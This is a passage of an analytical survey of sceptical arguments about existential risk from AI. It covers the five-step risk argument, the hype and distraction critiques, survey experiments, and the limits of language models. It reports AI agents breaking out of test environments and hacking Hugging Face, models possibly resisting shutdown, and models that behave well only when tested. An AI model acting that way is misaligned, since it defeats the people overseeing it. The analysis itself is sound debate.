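# Skepticism about existential risk from AI: the main arguments and how they hold up

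## What the risk argument claims and what sceptics deny

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction, or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Many AI researchers, and the heads of several leading AI companies, take that possibility seriously. Many other scientists, engineers and commentators doubt it, but these sceptics agree on little else. One expects machines to outthink people before long and sees no reason to fear them, while another holds that nobody could build such a machine. Many sceptics still worry about what AI will do to jobs, privacy or war.

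Permanent disempowerment means that people go on living, perhaps in comfort, but AI systems make the decisions that shape the future, and nobody can take the power back. The philosopher Toby Ord counts unrecoverable dystopias and permanent collapses of civilisation as existential, along with extinction. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) prefer to reserve the word for extinction, because that is what most people in the debate discuss. The wider sense is worth keeping, because an argument that AI could never kill everyone does not rule out disempowerment. People on both sides use the terms loosely. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, the AI researcher Lambert (2026) complains that people mean very different things by "existential risks".

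The harm could come from people or from AI systems themselves. People may misuse AI, for instance to design weapons. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 demonstration in which Fabio Urbina and others used a drug-discovery system to generate thousands of possible chemical weapons, some of them potentially deadlier than any known. Such misuse doesn't require an AI with goals of its own. Alternatively, an AI system may pursue goals its makers or users did not intend, which researchers call misalignment, and do so against human interests. Most of the literature, and most of the scepticism, concerns this second danger.

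### The risk argument in five steps

The standard case for existential risk from AI developed over about sixty years. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good described how machines might improve themselves. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in 2008 that advanced systems would seek survival and resources whatever their purpose. The philosopher Nick Bostrom combined these ideas in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, illustrated the difficulty of stating what we want with the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith later set out the case as a chain of premises and gave a probability for each.

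1. People can build AI far more capable than themselves, perhaps soon. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match people across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence would greatly exceed the best humans in almost all of them. The way from one to the other could be short if AI takes over the work of improving AI, since each better system would also be a better improver. That rapid rise is the intelligence explosion. As a small-scale example, the program AlphaZero taught itself the board game Go in 2017 and passed human ability within hours.

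2. Such ability brings great power. A system that understood markets better than any trader could earn money, for example, and pay people to do whatever it could not do itself.

3. Its goals may conflict with ours, and it would have reason to seek survival and resources. The first half rests on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The second half rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that very different final goals give reason to seek the same means. Take a system whose only goal is to prove theorems. It has a use for more computers, and it will prove nothing once somebody has switched it off.

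4. People may fail to notice or stop it. A system might behave well in every test because bad behaviour would lead its makers to retrain it, and behave otherwise once it was in use.

5. The result could be extinction or permanent loss of control. This takes no malice. People who drain a marsh to build houses bear the frogs no ill will.

The intelligence explosion is the most dramatic part of the argument but the easiest to do without, because steady progress could also lead to superintelligence. An explosion would mainly leave people less time to react, which would make step 4 more likely.

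### From Turing to Coxon

One way of rejecting the risk argument predates it. In a 1950 paper on whether machines can think, the mathematician Alan Turing listed the objections he expected. He called one "heads in the sand", the view that thinking machines would have dreadful consequences, so we should hope they are impossible. Turing thought people who felt this way needed consolation more than refutation. A year later, he wrote that thinking machines would probably take control at some stage.

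For decades few researchers treated that as a practical matter. In 2009 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence reviewed the idea of an intelligence explosion. Its members were sceptical of both the explosion and any large-scale loss of control. *AI Risk Skepticism*, by the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2021), reprints the passage. Bostrom's book raised the subject's standing, and by 2015 the physicist Stephen Hawking and the Microsoft founder Bill Gates were among those who had voiced concern.

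On 30 May 2023 hundreds of experts and public figures signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The organisers wanted to make it widely known how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. The Statement is therefore evidence only as testimony. It gives no supporting argument, probability or date, and two signatories could agree to it for quite different reasons. Suspicion of the executives' motives arose the same day, when the headline of the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the possibility of a marketing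 ploy.

The dispute reached a far larger public on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the two companies were racing toward self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". That summer, both companies had announced that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). Coxon's charge was narrower than many headlines suggested. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure around it, not fake, and thought that private companies should not be making such a decision alone.

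Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on giving AI the goals its makers intend, then publicly agreed with him. Hubinger's personal estimate of the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade was above 10%, and he added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. He rated the risk from existing models as low.

Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares that with 6.1 million for a very similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, and attributes the difference largely to timing, since public opinion had turned against data centres in the meantime. Lichtenberg also cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's "availability cascade", in which a claim comes to seem plausible because people keep hearing it. This can happen with true warnings as easily as false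 ones, so the size of the audience is not evidence either way. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said that he had left Anthropic two months before his equity would have vested, which is some evidence against the view that the warnings are sales talk.

Coxon testified to what people inside the companies believe, but the episode did not present the five steps to the public. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) accepted Coxon's account of those beliefs but pointed out that he had yet to explain how a superintelligence would get from having a motive to killing everyone. The replies that followed addressed different arguments, partly because Coxon had left his critics to guess which one he was making.

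### Earlier lists of objections

Yampolskiy's survey sorts about 35 objections to worrying about AI under six headings: priorities, technical matters, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. "Superintelligence is impossible" and "we can always just turn it off" both count as technical, "let the smarter beings win" comes under ethics, and Turing's "heads in the sand" comes under bias. Yampolskiy builds on earlier lists, including Turing's, and quotes Russell, who divides the objections he hears from technical audiences into three kinds: the problem is not real; it is real but we should not work on it; it is real but has an easy fix.

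Yampolskiy's catalogue is useful but not neutral. He likens scepticism about AI risk to climate change denial and looks for ways to reduce it among AI researchers. He does separate "deniers", who dismiss even the risks of systems already in use, from sceptics about superintelligence, and he concedes that the evidence on superintelligence is weaker because nobody can yet test such a system. A longer survey, *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), goes further and sorts objections "by the type of mistaken thinking involved". With headings such as "Crux of Time Illusion", it labels objections as mistaken before examining them. Both surveys reject most of the objections they list and often give only a line or two to the best case for scepticism.

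Swoboda and colleagues say that hardly any scholarly work develops the sceptical position rigorously and systematically, with exceptions such as a 2022 paper by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon. Sceptics have mostly made their case in interviews, opinion pieces and social media posts, which don't require them to state their premises, so someone has to supply the missing premises before anyone can test their objections. The lack of scholarly work does not show that the objections are bad. Swoboda and colleagues rebuild three popular ones premise by premise and judge them mostly unconvincing. One of these researchers works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

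### Which step each objection denies

Sorting objections by the step they deny shows how much each would settle if it were right, but not whether it is right.

| Objection | Step denied | What stays open even if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Current systems are too limited | 1, as to "soon" | Later systems, perhaps of another design |
| No machine can surpass the human mind | 1 altogether | Misuse of lesser AI |
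| More intelligence would not bring overwhelming power | 2 | Power that people hand over to AI bit by bit |
| Machines would have no motive to harm us | 3 | Harm on human orders |
| People could stop a dangerous system | 4 | Whether they would do so in time |
| Killing everyone is too hard | 5, as to extinction | Permanent loss of control |
| The warnings are hype, or a distraction | None | All five steps |
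| The probabilities are guesswork | None | All five steps, without a number |

Actual sceptics seldom fit a single row of the table. Marcus presumes that superintelligence will come eventually, does not believe that machines are trying to take over now or will be soon, and is most scornful of step 5. Lambert disputes the intelligence explosion in step 1. He thinks AI will speed up AI research, but that human bottlenecks and the models' uneven abilities will keep the gains well below what people inside the companies expect. TechCentral.ie's column *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* disputes step 3, arguing that a large language model (a system trained mainly to predict text) has no mind and so cannot decide to wipe anyone out. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, disputes the same step for nearly the opposite reason.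 She doubts that a truly superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, which amounts to rejecting the orthogonality thesis. These two objections can hardly both be true of the same machine, since the first denies that it has a mind and the second expects its intelligence to make it care about human values.

Sceptics' replies to step 4 are the shortest. The psychologist Steven Pinker's answer to an all-powerful doomsday computer is "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off, though by 2023 he was talking about existential risk himself, chiefly from malicious use. Step 2 gets less attention than the others in public argument. Yampolskiy's list includes a blunt version of the objection to it, that AI has no body and so cannot hurt us.

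Some objections do not dispute any step of the argument. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, treats the destruction of humanity by AI as a story that the industry itself has imposed. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), other critics accuse the companies of talking up danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would favour them. Yampolskiy made the opposite charge in 2021, that people whose income depends on AI have every reason to play down its dangers. Since each side can equally well accuse the other of self-interest, the accusation cannot settle which side is right, but it does affect how far to trust testimony such as the 2023 Statement and Coxon's posts.

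Some people who sound like sceptics have not taken a side. After Coxon's resignation, Hall interviewed Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits for *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*. Dinaburg regards the recent break-ins as security incidents that call for better security practice, and he declines to predict the future. His advice is about what to do first, and someone who accepted all five steps of the risk argument could follow it.

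### Unproven, small or zero

"I don't believe it" can mean three things, and they need different support.

To call the argument unproven, a sceptic only has to find one step that nobody has adequately supported. Lambert writes that we have no proof that self-improving AI causes the risks its builders forecast. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, makes a broader claim in *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), calling extinction forecasts "prophecies" that all depend on untestable assumptions. If they are right, nobody should feel sure that disaster is coming, but the lack of proof doesn't justify ruling it out, because its probability still depends on the rest of the evidence.

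To call the risk small is to make a positive claim, and a little arithmetic brings out what it takes. The probability that all five steps hold is the probability of step 1, times the probability of step 2 if step 1 holds, and so on down the list:

P(all five) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1–2) × P(4 given 1–3) × P(5 given 1–4)

If each of the five factors were 50%, for example, the product would be about 3%. At 80% each it would be about 33%, and at 90% about 59%. If any one factor is 1%, the total is at most 1%, however likely the rest. Michael Shermer, founder of the Skeptics Society, had this structure in mind when he objected that doomsday scenarios depend on a long series of ifs, any one of which may fail. He is right about the form of the argument, but moderate doubt about every step still leaves a few per cent, so a sceptic who wants a much smaller figure needs strong evidence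 against at least one step. The factors also depend on one another, and multiplying them as if they were independent can give too low a total. The product covers only this route, so misuse by people needs a separate estimate.

Whether a risk is "small" also depends on what is at stake. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone alive amounts to about eight million expected deaths, which most governments would not regard as negligible. Lambert considers complete extinction so unlikely that it "isn't worth discussing", though he thinks AI-caused disasters such as attacks on critical infrastructure are well worth debating. His dismissal of extinction depends on its probability being very low, and the lack of proof he points to elsewhere is not enough on its own to establish that.

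To establish that the risk is zero, a sceptic would have to show that some step in the risk argument is impossible because it conflicts with physics, logic or the concept of a machine. Few careful sceptics try to show this. Vermeer and his colleagues at RAND studied how AI might bring about extinction and found serious obstacles, but still wrote that the threats "cannot be ruled out".

The outcome and the period matter as much as the probability. In his headline, Marcus denies that AI will kill all humans by 2030. A reader could agree and still think loss of control by 2050 is quite likely.

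## The case that the warnings are hype and a distraction

Many of the best-known critics of the AI industry do not dispute the risk argument itself. Some distrust the people who make it. Others dislike how talk of extinction affects public debate, or think the main danger is careless and malicious people rather than the machines. Their objections matter because most people cannot check the risk argument themselves and have to decide whom to believe and what to worry about first.

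### Fear as a sales pitch

Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, is known for the phrase "stochastic parrot", meaning a chatbot that strings likely words together without understanding them. Asked in El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026) whether the apocalyptic warnings were an economic strategy, she said yes. She thinks people who predict doom and people who promise utopia tell the same story, in which all-powerful machines are inevitable and nearly here, so customers should buy one soon. *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026) quotes the book *The AI Con*, which calls the two camps "two sides of the same coin".

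Timnit Gebru, a former Google computer scientist who now runs the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Duran (2026), in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, that the warnings carry a "coded message" that AI will bring utopia if the right people control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does. She connects the recent alarm with the share listings OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing and the defence contracts they want. She also notes that rich backers of AI, such as Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, have talked about existential risk for as long as they have funded the field.

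None of this requires anyone to lie. Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined the word "criti-hype" for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Richard Seymour applies it to Coxon and Hubinger in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), though he accepts that both men mean what they say. He argues that a sincere belief can still serve a commercial purpose. If the technology is dangerous and somebody is going to build it anyway, then conscientious people had better get there first, which takes enormous sums of money. The science writer Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, also grants that many who sound the alarm act in good faith, but thinks their warnings can turn into "a kind of salesmanship", since a product that could end civilisation must be very powerful. Paris Marx, a Canadian critic of the technology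 industry, asks only that people treat the industry's warnings with caution and not assume that insiders are the most trustworthy narrators.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and formerly the White House's "AI czar", thinks the companies want regulation that favors them. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that in October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when rules that should restrain an industry end up serving its largest firms. A giant company can afford months of testing before each release and a start-up can't, so requiring approvals would protect the giants from competition whether or not it benefited the public. In a May 2025 podcast, quoted at length in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World*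 (2026), Sacks called loss of control and mass unemployment "legitimate things to worry about" but said companies had hyped them far beyond the evidence.

### What a motive can tell us

Even if Gebru and Sacks are right about every executive in the industry, that doesn't make the risk argument any better or worse. To refute it, a critic has to find a false premise or a bad inference, whatever the person making the argument earns. A theorem-proving system has a use for more computers no matter who points it out, and Turing and Good had no AI company to promote when they warned about machine intelligence.

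Testimony is different. When Hubinger put the chance of extinction above 10%, he was offering a judgement, and Ball complains with some justice that nobody asked how he had arrived at it. To weigh a statement like that, a listener needs to ask how much more likely the speaker would be to make it if the danger were real than if it were not:

odds after the warning = odds before × P(warning if the danger is real) ÷ P(warning if it is not)

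If an executive has a 60% chance of issuing a warning when the danger is real and a 20% chance when it is not, a warning triples the odds that the danger is real. If the hope of profit raises the 20% to 60%, the warning is no evidence either way. It would be evidence that AI is safe only if companies were more likely to warn of an imaginary danger than a real one. That isn't absurd, because tobacco companies spent decades playing down a real danger. But a sceptic who wants to treat the warnings as reassuring has to show that AI companies behave this way, and Bender, Gebru and Sacks do not try to.

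How much to discount a warning also depends on what the speaker is claiming. Anyone can examine Bostrom's reasoning, but outsiders can't examine the companies' unreleased models. Sacks told the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, "I don't see what you see in the lab", in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces. A financial motive does most damage to the credibility of claims about those models, because outsiders have only the company's word for them.

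Some critics of the industry think their fellow critics are too quick to explain the warnings by the industry's motives. In Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, the columnist finds the estimates of doom baseless but says that "they're just trying to scare us" fits too easily with what critics already assume.

### Evidence about the motives

AI companies can't have invented the fear as marketing, because it is older than they are. Turing voiced it in 1951, and Ball himself observes in Prospect that such warnings are nothing new. But the history also partly supports Seymour, because the fear later helped to raise money for OpenAI. He draws on Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, which documents how Musk and other early investors in the company constantly stressed the threat, and he adds that such fears were part of the case for founding it as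 a rival to Google's DeepMind.

Some of the people who warn about existential risk have little to gain from doing so. Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 to speak more freely. Swoboda and colleagues point out that the signatories of the 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* included academics, politicians and people from civil society who do not share the executives' potential self-interest. Academics do have an interest in attention and grants, and some grants come from donors who share the fear, but few academics depend on the sale of AI models for their income.

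Resignations are harder to explain as advertising. Coxon gave up unvested equity by leaving. Robert O'Callahan, who worked at Google on chips to make AI faster and cheaper, resigned because he thought AI was already progressing too fast. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reports O'Callahan's case in his newsletter thezvi, adds that the companies discourage current employees from discussing existential risk, mostly through workplace culture and sometimes by withholding permission. He argues that a company that wanted to spread fear would not silence the people best placed to spread it. Mowshowitz is a committed believer in the risk, but Swoboda and colleagues mention something similar from a different source. In 2024 whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's restrictive agreements kept employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. However, Hubinger gave his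 estimate in public and kept his job, and Seymour thinks the company approved his statement. Companies evidently tolerate some warnings, and the resignations are evidence about the people who resigned rather than about the companies' executives.

The companies' lobbying offers a better test. If firms warn only to impress customers, as Bender's version of the charge holds, they should resist binding rules, whereas if they warn to shut out competitors, as Sacks's version holds, they should ask for them. In 2025 Anthropic backed California's SB 53, which requires AI developers to be more transparent and protects whistleblowers. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly, while OpenAI said after the bill passed that it could "live with it". Anthropic's support fits Sacks's version,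 but its co-founder Jack Clark argued for simple rules with thresholds that protect start-ups, which a firm trying to crush start-ups would be unlikely to want. In June 2026 Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against an export control on its models, as Fortune (2026) reported. That episode is little evidence either way, because any exporter would fight such a control, whether it sincerely feared its own product or was trying to capture its regulator.

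Warnings about AI have not kept investors away. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). But an increase in funding after an increase in warnings doesn't show that the warnings caused it. Better models would produce both, since they attract investors and give researchers more reason to worry.

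Anthropic's share prospectus of October 2026 devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, while SpaceX's used 38 of more than 250, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic wrote that advanced systems without enough safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that its models might resist being shut down. Companies have to disclose risks before they sell shares, and Jay Ritter of the University of Florida said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that firms going public commonly list a great many. Their lawyers have strong reasons to include too much. The passage is therefore weak evidence that extinction is likely, but it is hardly an advertisement either. Anthropic also told investors that a serious accident at any AI company could bring public backlash and sweeping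 regulation that would harm the company, so it regards at least some kinds of fear as bad for its business.

Elsewhere the same document reads much more like Gebru's coded message. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* says Anthropic suggests it is best placed to deal with the dangers. One possible indication of how seriously the company takes them is the share of its AI research computing power used for safety work. That share was about 6% in a sample week in July, according to Anthropic's own figure, cited in Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

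Sacks proposed his own test in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress at the frontier and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. "Go ahead", he replied. He argued that if the two companies lead the field and their models scare them, they can slow down without anyone's permission. The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* quotes him as saying that if they don't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". The challenge is fair, and awkward for companies that call the danger extreme. But a frightened company might keep going because it expects a rival to overtake it, and Sacks himself thinks China is very unlikely to join any agreement. If the companies do slow down, he would attribute it to fear of lawsuits over cyberattacks. Gebru similarly says that the companies amplified the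 fear because they were about to list their shares, and that they now use it as an excuse not to list them. Both accounts would fit whatever the companies did, so the companies' actions aren't evidence for either.

The evidence does support the milder charge that Seymour and Ball make. Albergotti, who has long experience judging what companies tell reporters, concluded that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He also quotes Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, who agrees that Anthropic's employees are sincere but still calls the company hypocritical because it benefits from presenting safety as a problem it can solve. People can profit from a warning they believe. An executive's unsupported claim about the danger should count for less than an independent scientist's, but any argument the executive gives still needs an answer.

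### Does extinction crowd out everything else?

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted attention on biased systems, misinformation and the erosion of privacy. Ball's list includes fraud, lost jobs, deepfakes in elections and copyright violation. According to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), Bender told the BBC that the companies are saying "look over here" while they damage the environment and exploit workers.

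The complaint is about power as well as time. If the main danger comes from future machines that only a few engineers understand, governments will naturally turn to those engineers for advice and leave out people who know about policing, labour or copyright. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, fears that regulators who plan for "a future fantasy" will "lose sight of where the real power lies".

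Swoboda and colleagues call this the Distraction Argument and reduce it to two premises:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects: (a) it increases hype and investment; (b) technology executives dominate the policy debate while arguing for self-regulation; (c) companies steer public discussion towards future risks; (d) politicians aim their proposals at future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.

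They reject most of this. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which is a reason to discount their overall verdict a little, but anyone can check their arguments.

On investment, they accept that funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold, to $25.2 billion, in the year after ChatGPT appeared, but find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the growth. ChatGPT is the simpler explanation, since it could have set off both the investment and the worry. That seems right for the boom as a whole, but it doesn't fully explain OpenAI's funding if Hao and Seymour are right that fear helped to attract the founders' money. On executives, they reply that business leaders have long dominated policy debates in other industries, usually by playing dangers down, so their prominence in this one needs no special explanation. They also find little sign that companies steer discussion towards the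 future. Google's chief executive, for example, publicly called his company's historically inaccurate AI images "unacceptable" and took the feature offline.

They also argue that politicians are still addressing present harms. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems and vetoed one that focused on catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. These examples show that a government can attend to both present harms and catastrophic risk, but not what it would have done for the victims of biased software if nobody had mentioned extinction, which is the comparison the critics have in mind.

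The second premise depends on attention being fixed, so that more attention to one problem means less for another. Swoboda and colleagues think that worry about one danger can increase worry about others. They concede that some distraction is possible, because the two sets of problems sometimes call for different work. For example, removing biased material from a model's training data might help people who suffer discrimination now but do nothing to prevent a takeover.

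American opinion in September 2026 fits their view fairly well. According to figures from the pollster David Shor that Mowshowitz reproduces, 80% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would cause widespread job loss within five to ten years, and 64% thought the same of a threat to humanity's survival. Warnings of extinction had just reached their largest audience ever, yet more voters still thought job loss likely.

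Even if the Distraction Argument succeeded completely, it would show only what we should discuss, not how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe. A doctor who spends too long on a patient's possible tumour may neglect a broken arm, but that doesn't make the tumour less likely.

### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the second premise directly. They ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and registered their hypotheses in advance. In each experiment, one group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another group read five about present harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real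 headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in writing quality.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. If reading about extinction distracts people from present harms, those who read about it should rate present harms lower. The table shows how far the existential headlines moved the ratings. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after correcting for the large number of hypotheses.

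| What people rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
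| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

As expected, the headlines raised fear of catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Only one of the seven estimates for present harms is negative, a drop of 0.42 points in their rated impact. This is the paper's best evidence for distraction, but it just missed significance after the correction (P = 0.051). The drop did not recur in the third and largest study, where the published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4. That range is compatible with a slight distraction, but not with one as large as 0.42. All the groups in that study also rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

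Hoes and Gilardi's study is good evidence of how a few headlines affect members of the public over the next few minutes. But it measured concern, and the Distraction Argument is largely about allocation. A participant can rate several harms at 8, while legislatures, foundations and newspapers have to divide limited time, money and space among them. Participants also saw five headlines once, in early 2024, rather than weeks of continuous coverage like that of September 2026. Hoes stated the conclusion modestly in the University of Zurich announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. Finding out whether it does so in parliaments, foundations and newsrooms would require tracking bills, grants and news coverage over time.

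Warnings about extinction may also draw less attention away from other issues than their critics suppose. In November 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues reported that campaigns built around existential risk had failed to mobilise people for long, while concern rose when messages focused on jobs, relationships or mental health. Coxon's posts ten months later made that finding look less secure. Shor estimated that the importance voters attach to AI had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year, though it still ranked 22nd of 39 issues.

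### People as the real danger

Other critics accept that AI could do terrible harm but blame people for it. TechCentral.ie names autonomous weapons and easier design of weapons of mass destruction as plausible routes to disaster, but says that in both cases "the issue is humans". The roboticist Noel Sharkey says the risk lies in "the natural stupidity of believing the hype".

Their best recent example is the Hugging Face incident, one of the break-outs of summer 2026, in which agents that OpenAI was testing hacked a platform where developers share AI models. News reports described a system that had "gone rogue". But according to Melanie Mitchell, whose account Ball passes on, OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking, and its engineers had accidentally left a route to the internet. She says they could have switched the system off at any time if they had been watching.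 Ball objects that talk of rogue agents excuses the company, as if nobody had chosen to run the software.

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning as the Argument from Human Frailty, where "frailty" covers ignorance, carelessness and malice in those who design, use or regulate AI:

1. AI poses an existential risk only where human frailty plays a part.
2. If so, reducing the relevant frailties reduces the risk.
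3. Therefore, reducing those frailties reduces existential risk from AI.
4. We have good reason to reduce them anyway.
5. If 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to spend significant resources on scenarios involving superintelligence or an AI takeover.

The conclusion is that there is little need to study AI takeovers. Swoboda and colleagues don't dispute premise 4, and they agree that better human conduct would prevent many serious harms. They mainly dispute premise 5. Having a good reason to train engineers and enforce safety rules doesn't remove the reason to study takeovers, and nobody has shown that doing both would take too many resources. It may even be impossible to do the first without the second, because knowing which human failings could lead to a catastrophe requires working out how the catastrophe would happen.

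They also doubt premise 1. Several research groups could each work carefully, unaware of the others, and produce results that are dangerous in combination, without any individual having obviously failed. A defender could answer that combining the results without enough thought was itself a failing, but then every technological accident in history would count as human frailty, and we would learn nothing about AI from the premise. We also can't assume that people will overcome their limits in time. Swoboda and colleagues note that leading experts such as Hinton and Yann LeCun differ so wildly in their assessments that at least one camp must be fundamentally wrong, which suggests that humanity may not be good at judging the danger. People learn from accidents with most technologies, but they might get only one attempt with a superintelligence.

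Defenders of the risk argument could accept premise 1 without weakening their case. Building a machine that nobody can control is a human failing, as is not noticing in time, and Step 4 is the claim that people may fail in just this way. Mitchell's account of the Hugging Face incident therefore identifies who was responsible, but that doesn't make another incident less likely. Human mistakes also matter more when agents are actively looking for a way out, and her account covers only half of what happened, since the agents got out by exploiting software flaws that nobody had known about.

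The argument from frailty is much stronger as practical advice. At a Senate hearing on rogue AI in September 2026, Alex Turner submitted a statement asking for whistleblower protection, rapid incident reporting, containment that begins during training, and real legal liability for developers. Ball, Mitchell and Coxon could all support most of that. They would disagree about a system that deceives careful people. Anthropic conceded in a draft prospectus that a model's awareness of being tested "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", and engineers could not remove that limitation by paying closer attention.

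## The case that current systems are too limited

Many scientists doubt that today's methods will lead to the kind of AI described in step 1 of the risk argument. They expect large language models to stall well short of AGI however much companies spend on them, and they conclude that loss of control is at most a distant worry. This objection is easier to test than complaints about the industry's motives because it comes with predictions about what AI systems will and won't be able to do, and enough years have passed to check many of them.

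### What language models lack

Large language models learn about the world mostly through text. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks this rules out general intelligence. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) quotes him and Jacob Browning as writing that a system trained only on language would never come close to a human mind, "even if trained from now until the heat death of the universe". Such a system lacks a dependable world model, meaning an internal picture of the world that it could use to predict what would happen if something changed. A child who has knocked over a few cups knows what will happen to the next one, but writers seldom spell that out because they assume readers already know it.

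A further reason is that a system that only reads or watches typically learns which things go together, whereas one that acts can test what causes what. This point comes from a report on the future of the field by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a professional society (AAAI, 2025), which adds that having a body is enough to acquire the ability to test causes but not strictly necessary.

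Language models also stop learning when their training ends. A new employee gets better every week, but a model that solves a problem on Monday starts from the same place on Tuesday unless somebody has saved notes for it to read. In *Continual Learning*, Henning calls the ability to keep learning the missing piece of AGI. He cites Hendrycks and others, who compared AI with the range of human mental abilities in 2025 and found essentially no progress on long-term memory.

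Invented facts also have to do with memory. A model rebuilds its answers from fragments spread through the network rather than looking them up in a store, as AAAI explains, and a plausible reconstruction can be false. Newer models don't always invent less. Brookings reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 made up answers about 37% of the time, compared with nearly 60% for GPT-4o, but that the reasoning systems OpenAI had released by mid-2025 did worse than their predecessors.

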